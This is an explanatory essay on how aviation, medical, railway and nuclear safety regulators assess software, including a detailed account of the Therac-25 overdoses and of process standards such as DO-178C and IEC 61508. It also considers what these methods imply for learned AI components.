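# How safety regulators in rail, aviation, medicine and nuclear power have handled software failures, and what that predicts for learned AI components

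## The regulators, and what software changed

Safety regulators are public bodies that can legally keep a dangerous technology out of service until its makers or operators have shown that they control the danger. The regulators of aircraft, railways, medical devices and nuclear reactors built their methods around equipment that breaks or wears out. Software now does much of that equipment's work, from steering airliners to shutting down reactors. It doesn't break or wear out, but it can kill someone even when it does exactly what its specification requires. The same regulators now also face learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

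### Who approves, who operates, who investigates

In civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs for the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so for the EU. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA calls its rules for aircraft systems "performance-based". The manufacturer must show that a system performs its intended function and introduces no unacceptable hazard, but it can largely choose the design. Airlines operate the aircraft, and a separate body investigates crashes. In the United States, this is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can recommend changes but cannot order them.

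The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including many that are only software. It sorts them into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a maker must prove before selling a device. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes three routes to market. A moderate-risk device usually goes through 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. A novel device of low or moderate risk can enter through a *de novo* request. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. No independent board routinely investigates when a device harms a patient; makers report adverse events to the FDA, which decides how to respond.

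A single body approves reactors, inspects them and investigates incidents. In the United States this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and in Great Britain it is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR oversees 36 licensed sites, each under a licence with 36 conditions, according to the Institute for Government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation*. The licence holder runs the plant and is responsible for its safety. Each site has its own inspector, who spends about one week in four there and follows up incidents, according to ONR's *Nuclear site licensing*. ONR's powers range from giving advice to prosecuting. The regime is being revised after a 2025 review found it overly complex and risk averse. The government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026.

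British railways separate the roles more sharply. Network Rail manages the main line's track and signalling, and train companies run the trains. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) certifies operators, monitors them and can prosecute. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) looks for the causes of accidents and does not consider blame or liability. Under the *MoU between RAIB, BTP, and ORR* (2020), an agreement that also covers the British Transport Police (BTP), RAIB normally interviews witnesses first and cannot share their statements without their consent or a court order. A signaller can therefore describe a mistake to RAIB with less fear that the statement will reach a prosecutor.

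### Approval, change and operation

All of these regulators can act on a product when they approve it, when its maker changes it, and while it is in use.

Applicants for approval bear the burden of proof. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission require licensees to demonstrate adequate control of the risks, according to their paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). In Britain, licensees do this with a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the Sizewell B reactor, for example, analysis and test results had to justify the computerised protection system. ONR checks a sample of each safety case, guided by the potential consequences.

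When a maker changes an approved product, the regulator may have to approve it again. The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay much as it was, so a maker that wants to alter the device generally has to file again. Since 2022, US law has made an exception for changes the maker can foresee. If the FDA approves a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in advance, the maker can change the device within set limits without a new submission. In aviation, a manufacturer that adds an AI component to an already certified aircraft must have the aircraft certified again.

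In operation, regulators inspect, collect reports and order corrections. ORR, in *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), insists that railway businesses thoroughly investigate any "wrong-side failure", a signalling failure that leads to an unsafe condition. The findings may force a change, and the change may need approval, so approval, operation and change form a loop. At approval, a regulator has only tests and arguments, and the public has not yet been exposed to any risk. Operation then provides facts, which are better evidence, but passengers and patients are at risk while the regulator collects them.

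### Relays and programs

Regulators begin their reasoning with the hazard, a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as two trains being authorised to be on the same track. Equipment can cause a hazard in two different ways.

A random hardware failure occurs when a part breaks or wears out, and engineers can measure how often this happens. For example, the contacts of a relay, an electrically operated switch long used in railway signalling, can weld themselves shut. If engineers run 1,000 relays for 10,000 hours each and five fail this way, the rate is five failures per ten million hours of operation. Designers can use such rates to calculate how much a second relay reduces the risk. If each relay has a one in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously in a year, and both must fail before a signal wrongly shows green, the chance of losing both in the same year is one in a million, provided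 they fail independently. Replacing a worn-out relay restores the system to its earlier condition.

A design fault, also called a systematic fault, is an error in requirements, design or code. It is present in every copy and appears whenever its triggering conditions occur. The millennium bug, for example, affected programs that stored the year as two digits. They could mistake 2000 for 1900, and every copy was due to do so at the same midnight. Design faults also led to the massive overdoses that the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients in the 1980s. The error can be in the specification rather than the code. MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, did what its designers had specified.

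The probability calculation used for backup relays doesn't work for software. If a designer backs up a faulty program with a second copy and feeds both the same inputs, they fail together, so the chance of losing both is the same as the chance of losing one.

Testing a program also proves less than testing a structure. A bridge that has carried ten tonnes will usually carry eight. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a British study group on nuclear safety, points out that software usually has no equivalent of a smaller load. A program that handled one input correctly may fail on an input very close to it, and the number of possible inputs is enormous. Removing a bug also changes the design, so the corrected program may contain a new fault and be less reliable than the old one. The group cites a change to the software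 of American telephone switches that seemed too small to need testing but brought down long-distance service on the eastern seaboard for several hours. It concluded that in many cases the only safe course is to treat a changed program as a new one and evaluate it from the start.

None of this makes software worse than the equipment it replaced. In the early 1980s, Canada's CANDU reactors were among the first to use programmable computers in deciding when to shut down. Littlewood and colleagues cite a record of 288 computer-years in which every computer failure was safe, meaning that it made an unnecessary shutdown more likely but did not make a necessary one less likely. About one in four failures in the conventional parts of the same system was potentially unsafe. A record of 288 computer-years still cannot rule out a rare and catastrophic fault, and the nuclear industry found it hard to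 show in advance that the computers would do well. Hardware has design faults too. Littlewood and colleagues mention a study that attributed 23% of accidents with industrial pipework and vessels to design faults, and they assume that modern microprocessors also contain such faults.

Regulators came to rely on process assurance because nobody could measure failure rates as low as safety required. They accept software based on how rigorously its makers specified, built and checked it, and they require more rigour, defined as a higher integrity level, for more severe hazards.

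### What makes a component "learned"

A conventional reactor protection program contains rules that engineers wrote, such as one that shuts the reactor down when the pressure passes a limit. An assessor can find the line of code that implements a rule, trace it to a requirement and trace the requirement to a hazard.

A driverless vehicle on a nuclear site might use a learned component to find people in camera images so that it can stop for them. Nobody knows how to write a rule for which patterns of pixels make a person, so the developer collects images, marks the people in them, and runs a training algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the component's internal numbers, called weights, until the component's outputs match the marks closely enough. The developer then tests the component on images kept out of training. The vehicle carries the finished weights, of which there are thousands or far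 more, and ordinary software that does the arithmetic.

The FAA calls such a component "learned, rather than designed", and says the problem is in tracing requirements. An assessor can still check that the software multiplies and adds the weights correctly. But no written rule links an input to its output, so the assessor can't trace anything in the weights back to the requirement to find people.

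In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, the consultancy Adelard says that the training data serves as the missing specification. If the developer collected images only in daylight, the component in effect has a daylight specification, whatever the requirements document contains. Adelard adds that if anyone could state the right answer for every possible input, they could probably build the function without AI. The gap in the specification is therefore usually the reason for using a learned component, and seldom a lapse that a more careful developer could have avoided. EASA (2026) likewise told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and the learning process.

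Retraining raises a further problem because it can shift all the weights at once, whereas a programmer who corrects a rule can often work out which other parts of the program depend on it. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict what a modification will do to any but the simplest models. A developer who adds night-time images to fix a weakness may find that the component now misses people it used to detect by day, so all the testing has to be done again.

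A learned component's mistakes are hard to classify as design faults or random failures. Every copy with the same weights makes the same mistake on the same image, as it would with a design fault. But nobody can list the images that trigger the mistakes, so Adelard thinks it more practical to treat them as random and estimate how often they occur. That is reasonable in the absence of a better method. Unlike a relay's failure rate, though, the estimate holds only while the images in service resemble the test images, and a second copy of the component adds no protection against these mistakes.

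All this applies to components whose weights stay fixed once they enter service, which the FAA calls "learned" AI. It calls systems that keep adjusting themselves in use "learning" AI, and treats them as a matter for research. Adelard says an assurance case for a learning system would have to show that every possible future change in behaviour is safe, which it thinks is infeasible in most cases.

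### Old methods on a new kind of part

The regulators differ widely in their experience with learned components. The FDA lists about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices, the first from 1995, although the Congressional Research Service had found no sign by June 2026 that any used generative AI. ONR reports in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) that nuclear installations have only limited examples of AI in operational use, particularly for functions related to safety. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses and move on to higher-risk ones.

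The FAA expects its performance-based rules to be adequate for learned components, and ONR expects the same of its own framework. ONR examined two image-analysis proposals with industry and other regulators and found no fundamental reason why they would be incompatible with British nuclear regulation. Both regulators are probably right. A rule that requires a manufacturer to demonstrate safety does not mention any technology, so a new technology can hardly make it obsolete. The difficulty, however, is in the methods of demonstrating safety. The FAA calls the existing guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate, and Adelard doubts that, in many cases, any amount of testing could give the confidence that assessors expect of conventional software.

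Some of the regulators' older methods fail visibly when applied to learned components. An engineer who tries to trace a weight to a requirement, for example, will find that it can't be done. Other failures are harder to notice because a manufacturer can still carry out the method. It can follow a development standard exactly and file all the usual records, even if the steps that once removed faults from a program no longer remove them from a learned component. The question for each method is therefore whether it still works on learned components or only appears to.

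## Design faults and random failures: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had assessed its safety the way engineers assess equipment that breaks, by assigning probabilities to failures of parts, and had excluded software errors from the calculation. No official inquiry took place, so *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the case from lawsuits, letters and government memos.

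### One beam, two treatments

A medical accelerator fires a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, the electrons treat the patient directly, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, the beam hits a target and produces X-rays, which pass through a cone-shaped filter that evens them out. The filter absorbs so much that X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times greater. The main hazard is that the electron beam reaches a patient at this higher current without the target and filter in the way.

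The Therac-25 carried its magnets, target and filter on a turntable, which the computer rotated to put the right equipment in the beam's path. In the field-light position, a mirror let the operator aim with ordinary light, and the beam was not supposed to fire. Earlier machines had electromechanical interlocks that stopped the beam from starting when the turntable was in the wrong position. For the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks.

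A single programmer wrote the Therac-25 software over several years, starting from the program for an older machine, the Therac-6. AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. Both older machines could work without a computer and had kept their hardware interlocks. The same manager told users that the Therac-25 software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

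### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and a dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people exposed. The doses below are estimates, because clinics that later simulated the faults got very different results.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Cause |
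|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Unknown, probably software |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Survived with scarring and minor disability | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months | Data-entry fault |
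| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks | Data-entry fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died of complications in April | Counter fault |

In the March accident at Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit when the prescription called for electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e", pressed the return key through the remaining fields and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested. That reading was far too low because the beam was so intense that it had saturated the instruments measuring the dose.

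The operator pressed the "P" key to proceed. Operators did this routinely because the machine stopped so often. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and he was getting off the table when the beam came on again.

### An edit within eight seconds

The Therac-25's program ran several tasks at once, and they exchanged information through shared variables without properly coordinating their access. The result could therefore depend on which task acted first, a problem programmers call a race condition. The accidents at Tyler involved a race condition of this kind.

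1. A keyboard task stored the mode and energy that the operator typed in a shared variable. When the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the task recorded that data entry was complete.
2. A data-entry task read one half of the variable, chose the matching beam settings and began to set a series of magnets that steer the beam. This took about eight seconds.
3. The program was meant to look for edits during those eight seconds, but only while a certain flag was on. The routine that timed the first magnet switched the flag off when it finished. Any later edit therefore had no effect on the beam settings.
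4. Another task read the other half of the variable and moved the turntable to suit the mode now on the screen.
5. Once the magnets were ready, the data-entry task checked whether the cursor had ever reached the command line. It had, so the program moved on to the next stage.

If an operator changed "x" to "e" within eight seconds, the turntable was set for electrons but the beam was set for X-rays. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the program apparently did not check that the beam matched the turntable. A slow typist would never have triggered the fault, but the Tyler operator had become fast through practice. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce Malfunction 54, and he had to practise before he could type fast enough to do it at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

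AECL corrected the fault by keeping the flag on until the last magnet was set and by adding a variable that showed whether the cursor was still away from the command line.

### A counter that returned to zero

The second Yakima accident came from a different error. The operator had moved the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position.

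While the machine waited for its parts to be ready, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a variable called Class3. If Class3 was not zero, another task checked the turntable's position, and the program blocked the beam if the position was wrong. But Class3 was stored in one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to zero, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass.

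The operator gave the command at such a moment. The beam came on at full energy with only the mirror in its path, and a patient due to receive 86 rads received about a hundred times as much. AECL corrected this by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding one to it.

No part had broken in either case, but both faults looked like random failures because they were rare and brief and didn't recur when engineers tested the machine. AECL had blamed the Hamilton overdose on a momentary failure of a microswitch that sensed the turntable's position, although it could neither reproduce the failure nor find anything wrong with the switch. Leveson and Turner think software was the likelier cause, and an FDA official suspected the same error as at Yakima. Leveson and Turner also point out that investigators can always attribute a software error to a momentary hardware failure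 if the machine, like the Therac-25, keeps no record of what its program did.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

The data-entry error was also in the Therac-20, where it hurt nobody. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began using it. This could happen three times a week and then stop for months. After hearing about Tyler, he experimented and found that certain ways of editing the prescription made them trip. The students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in ways experienced operators did not. Each time the error occurred, circuits independent of the computer kept the beam off.

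In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, Leveson (1995) uses the case to distinguish reliability, which is how consistently a component works, from safety, which is whether the whole system avoids harm. The Therac-25's software was highly reliable. It worked tens of thousands of times before anyone received an overdose, and AECL concluded from this that it was safe. Borger's Therac-20 could fail several times a week and still be safe, because its circuits made the software's errors harmless. AECL reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25 without including those circuits.

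The fuses also show why a design fault has no failure rate independent of how the software is used. The program in Chicago was the same in a quiet month as in a week with three shutdowns, and only the operators had changed. If AECL had measured the rate with experienced staff, it could have recorded almost no failures and learned little about what would happen with students.

### The fault tree

In March 1983, AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety with a fault tree, which works backwards from a hazard to the events that could cause it. The probabilities of these events roughly add up if any one of them is enough to cause the hazard. If several independent events must happen together, such as the failures of backup relays, their probabilities multiply. The branches end in basic events whose rates are supposed to be known, such as the failure of a resistor.

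AECL's fault tree included the computer. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number. The assumptions listed in the report explain how the numbers could be so small. AECL held that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It assumed, correctly, that software does not wear out. It attributed errors in running the program to faulty hardware or to random disturbances from alpha particles and electromagnetic noise.

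The chance of selecting the wrong mode, however, has two parts:

P(wrong mode) ≈ P(hardware disturbs the computer) + P(an error in the program takes effect)

AECL estimated the probability of a random hardware failure and in effect set the probability of a software error causing the same failure to zero. That second probability depends on whether the program contains such an error and how often operators trigger it. Every copy of the program contained one, and operators triggered it whenever they edited the mode fast enough. Data on circuits and alpha particles could not have revealed the error or how often operators would trigger it. AECL's figure of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million, may have been right for the hardware, but at Tyler a single machine combined the wrong beam with the wrong turntable position twice in three weeks.

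After the Hamilton accident, AECL redesigned the microswitch circuit and told its customers that the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL had simply multiplied in the failure probability of a microswitch, typically about one in 100,000. When the first Yakima patient developed striped burns three months later, the hospital's staff considered whether an overdose was the cause. Their physicist later wrote that they had rejected the idea partly because of AECL's figure.

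AECL's later analysis, which the FDA required, did include software errors. AECL gave every kind of software error the same rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's past performance. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car. AECL conceded in its report that the results depended on the rate chosen, and it hired a consultant to inspect the most critical code. The consultant found no incorrect path through the parts that controlled beam scanning and energy selection, but could not be highly confident in them because the code was complex and time was short. AECL therefore fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

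Probabilities can apply to software. A failure rate counted in real use is evidence of how often the software will fail in similar use, although nobody can run enough tests to confirm a rate as low as one in a billion. AECL did not base its early figures on such a count.

### What the FDA could demand

The FDA had allowed the Therac-25 onto the market after comparing it with older devices, without examining the design in depth. Once the FDA knew of a defect, it had greater powers under US law on radiation-emitting products. It could declare the machine defective and require AECL to notify all purchasers and submit a corrective action plan for FDA approval.

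AECL's first remedy after the Tyler accidents was to write to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986. It rejected AECL's letter because the letter didn't describe the defect or the hazard, gave no reason for the change and implied that the inconvenience to operators mattered more than the need to disable the key.

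The first corrective action plan, in June, corrected the data-entry error and added a circuit that would shut off the beam, independently of the software, after one abnormally strong pulse. The FDA agreed with the plan's general direction but asked how AECL had developed the software, what its revised requirements were, how the changes would affect the rest of the program and how AECL would test them. AECL answered in September that it had no single test plan or report for the software, because it had tested hardware and software "separately and together over many years". An FDA reviewer noted an apparent lack of software specifications. In December the agency asked for better error messages and insisted that AECL repeat rigorous tests after every change to the program.

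These were the right questions to ask about a design fault, because identifying an error requires a specification, and finding out what a correction has damaged requires a test plan. But the correspondence took months, and hospitals went on treating patients under temporary instructions. The second Yakima overdose happened in January 1987. According to an FDA report, an AECL manager said that the changes planned after Tyler, which AECL had not yet installed, would have prevented it. In hindsight, the independent circuit should have come before the argument over documents. Canada's radiation regulator had asked for an independent turntable interlock in November 1985, but AECL had not fitted one.

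After Yakima, the FDA stopped relying on software corrections. According to an internal memo of February 1987, quoted by Leveson and Turner, the agency could not possibly find all the ways the software could fail. At the request of the FDA and its Canadian counterpart, AECL told hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The FDA also demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL, the regulators and the machine's users met in March and agreed on their priorities in a day. Even then, a reviewer found that AECL's test data showed the data-entry correction did not work. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and promised to repeat the test.

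AECL issued the fifth and final version of the plan in July 1987. Besides correcting the known errors, it included:

- a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse
- a sensor that showed operators the exact position of the turntable
- interlocks to keep the beam off when the turntable was in the wrong place
- a full reset after any fault related to the dose, so that nobody could simply press "P".

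Ed Miller, the FDA official who dealt with AECL, wrote that year that he could not be certain the agency and AECL had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe. The pulse circuit justified much of that confidence, because it would respond to an excessive pulse even if no one had found the error that caused it.

### Design controls

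The FDA's 1978 manufacturing rules covered how companies produced devices but not how they designed them. Such rules do little to prevent design faults, since a factory can copy a faulty program perfectly. Congress gave the agency authority over design in 1990, and the FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) introduced design controls under that authority. The FDA justified the controls with studies of recalls, which found that about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls between 1983 and 1989 came from the design. Among software problems, the share was over 90%, usually because the maker had not validated the program before production.

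A panel of engineers and regulatory specialists reviewed 100 design-related recalls and judged that design controls would have prevented about 73% of them. The FDA's contractor used these judgments to estimate that the rule would save 36 to 43 lives a year. Because the estimate rests on opinions about what might have happened, it is better evidence that the rule would save lives than of how many it would save. The FDA began enforcing the design controls in June 1998.

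Under these controls a maker writes down what the device must do, reviews the design as it develops, and checks every later change before introducing it. In the training presentation *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, the FDA's Joseph Tartal explains that the verification step shows the maker built the device correctly, and the validation step shows it built the correct device. Verification might have exposed the fault in the Therac-25's counter if someone had examined what happened on the 256th pass. Validation might have led someone to ask why nothing independent of the computer kept the beam off when the turntable was in the wrong place. In February 2026 the FDA replaced its own wording with that of the international standard ISO 13485, removing the term "design controls" but keeping the steps.

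The FDA developed its advice on software separately. It tried to write one general software policy but gave up because software products were multiplying too quickly, according to Mintz's *Coverage of FDA’s AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021). Instead, it issued many non-binding guidance documents. Its guidance on what a maker should submit about a device's software dates from 1998, with new versions in 2005 and 2023.

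In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) returned to the case after thirty years and found limited progress. She had praised the FDA's response to the accidents, but now called its follow-through weak and said the agency put more effort into collecting reports about accelerators than into preventing accidents. In her experience, nearly all software accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors like those in the Therac-25. Yet most safety standards for software still concentrate on whether the code meets its requirements.

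Leveson also rejects probabilistic risk assessment for software. In every software accident she had studied, someone had used such an assessment to argue that the accident could not happen. This is a serious warning, but her sample includes only systems that had accidents, so it can't show how often the method misleads. As an alternative, she offers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and so excludes predicted probabilities. Before the programme, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years. By 2017, the programme had gone 54 years without losing one, but it had changed much more than the use of probabilities.

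### Is a misclassification a design fault?

A learned component that a hospital uses to find tumours on scans can miss one even when nothing has broken and no programmer has written a wrong line of code.

A missed tumour resembles a design fault in that every copy of the component repeats the miss. Sometimes the developer can find the trigger. If the component misses tumours next to metal hip implants because the training scans contained no implants, the mistake lies in the choice of scans, much as the mistake in most of the accidents Leveson describes lies in the requirements. The comparison is weaker when the misses have no visible pattern. AECL could find and change the instruction that let the Class3 variable return to zero, but nobody can point to the weight that caused a particular miss. The developer may also have met every requirement, including one that permits a 2% miss rate.

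That 2% is the best reason to call the misses random. Unlike AECL's 10⁻¹¹, it is a measurement. The developer can count the misses, for example 20 in 1,000 test scans that show tumours, and doctors can weigh the rate as they weigh the error rate of a blood test. But the rate can change with the patients, as it changed with the students in Chicago, and an average can hide a much higher rate in one group. If 5% of the patients have implants, and the component misses 40% of their tumours and no others, the overall rate is still 2%.

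A learned component's mistakes are arguably neither random failures nor design faults. Engineers deal with a random failure by replacing the part and with a design fault by correcting the design. A new copy of a learned component makes the same mistakes, and retraining may create new ones. The component also doesn't depart from a specification, because no specification states the right answer for each scan. These differences are real, but a regulator who chooses neither category has no method to apply. Conventional software also differs less from learned components than it seems to, since before the second Yakima accident nobody could have listed the conditions that triggered the counter fault.

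"Design fault" is the safest of the three answers for deciding how to protect patients, with the measured rate treated as information about one set of conditions. A developer who wrongly treats a patternless miss as a design fault risks only wasting time looking for a cause. AECL made the opposite mistake and used its calculations to reassure a hospital that had just burned a patient. The 1987 remedy is harder to apply to learned components. A simple circuit could protect patients from the Therac-25's errors because too strong a pulse is always dangerous and easy to measure. No such measurement reveals a missed tumour, and a hospital that had one would hardly need the learned component.

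## Judging software by how it was developed

After the Therac-25 overdoses, the FDA asked AECL for specifications and test plans rather than a better failure rate. Aviation and railway regulators also judge software mainly by how its makers developed it. Measuring how often software fails by running it takes far too long when a failure could kill hundreds of people.

### Three billion hours

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of r per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵗ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below r needs a failure-free run so long that a program with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

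e⁻ʳᵗ = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

To show with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in 1,000 hours, a tester needs about 3,000 hours without a failure. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives 4.6/r hours for 99% confidence, where r is the hourly failure rate to be ruled out. If a failure occurs during the test, more hours are needed.

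The most dangerous failures on airliners must usually be rarer than one in a billion flying hours (a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour). Confirming that takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure. Each aircraft also has many systems that could fail this way.

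Testing many copies at once doesn't solve the problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and such equipment is so expensive that they can rarely afford more than ten.

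Faster testing helps only some programs. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can test each input in a tenth of a second, the same requirement takes about 16 months to test. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs every second, so there is no idle time to skip. The tester must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

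Another approach is to fix faults as they appear and predict future reliability from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini found that this works for modest reliability targets but fails for very high ones, because the common faults show up first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. In one command-and-control system, testers raised the average time between failures from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, a less than fourfold improvement that took nearly twelve times as much testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

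Littlewood and Strigini also say that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. Anyone who expects a million hours without failure must have a reason other than the test. Regulators look for that reason in how the makers specified, built and checked the program.

### One requirement, from hazard to test

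*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that the FAA certifies a whole aircraft or engine, not its software separately. The manufacturer proposes a "means of compliance", a way of showing that each system meets the rules. For software, the usual means is DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA and EASA accept. The manufacturer's safety engineers assign each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have.

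| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition's own effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
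| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

A typical objective is that every line of code can be traced to a requirement. At level A, someone other than the author must check 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 5 of the 62 at level C.

Ground spoilers give a simplified example of how the objectives fit together. They are panels on top of the wings that rise after landing, so that the wings stop lifting and the aircraft's weight presses on its wheels. If they rose in flight, the aircraft could crash, so their software belongs at level A.

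1. The safety assessment names the hazard, and the system engineers write a requirement that the spoilers must not extend in flight.
2. The software engineers turn this into a rule for the program. It may extend the spoilers only if the pilot has armed them and either the main wheels carry the aircraft's weight or they are spinning faster than a set speed.
3. A more detailed requirement says which sensors supply each fact, how often the program reads them and what it does if they disagree.
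4. A programmer writes a line of code that says, in effect, "if armed and (weight or spinning), extend".
5. Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code, and measure which parts of the code those tests exercise.

This measurement is called structural coverage. At level A, the four tests below are enough for the programmer's line.

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Correct result |
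|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Extend |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay down |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay down |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Extend |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 differ only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 differ only in the spinning. These pairs show that each condition can change the result on its own. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", test 1 would fail. A single test with all three conditions true would have run the same line without revealing the mistake.

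Measuring coverage can also reveal code that shouldn't be there. If tests based on the requirements never reach some line, either the testers missed a case or the line does something nobody asked for. The manufacturer has to find out which and deal with it.

None of this shows that the requirement is right. Suppose the aircraft lands in a crosswind on a flooded runway. It touches down on one side first, and the wheels on that side slide across the water without spinning up. The program detects neither full weight nor spinning wheels, so it keeps the spoilers down even though the aircraft is on the ground and needs to stop. The program has met its requirement and would pass all four tests. DO-178C largely takes such requirements as given. Engineers develop them under separate standards, ARP4754B for developing systems and ARP4761A for assessing their safety (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024,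 *ML meets aerospace*).

### Safety integrity levels

Makers of industrial safety equipment follow the general standard IEC 61508, and makers of railway software in Europe follow EN 50716, published in 2023. Both grade software by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to the strictest, SIL 4. EN 50716 adds a "basic integrity" grade below SIL 1. Both standards list techniques, with a strength of recommendation for each one at each level, whereas DO-178C mostly sets objectives and leaves the manufacturer to choose how to meet them.

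IEC 61508 also sets a maximum failure rate for each SIL. A safety function that works continuously must fail less than once in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and less than once in 100 million hours at SIL 4. Ladkin calculates that confirming these rates by testing would take 300,000 failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. But he notes that the rates apply to the whole safety function and to random failures. IEC 61508 treats software failures as systematic and sets no rate for them. "SIL 4 software" therefore means software developed using the techniques for SIL 4, whether or not anyone has measured how often it fails.

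According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but states elsewhere that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### The evidence for process assurance

Regulators have known since the 1980s that process assurance doesn't prove how likely software is to fail. The airliner requirement of 10⁻⁹ officially excludes software faults. An earlier edition of DO-178C explained that it set no failure probability for software because no available method gave results that deserved enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini interpret this as an admission that aviation requires a very low failure probability, cannot confirm that software achieves it, and accepts software by some other, insufficient method. *Design for Validation* quotes a similar admission by Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British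 authority that certified the Airbus A320, which depends on computers for its control. Perry conceded that the authority could not establish some things about the aircraft's software "to a fully verifiable level".

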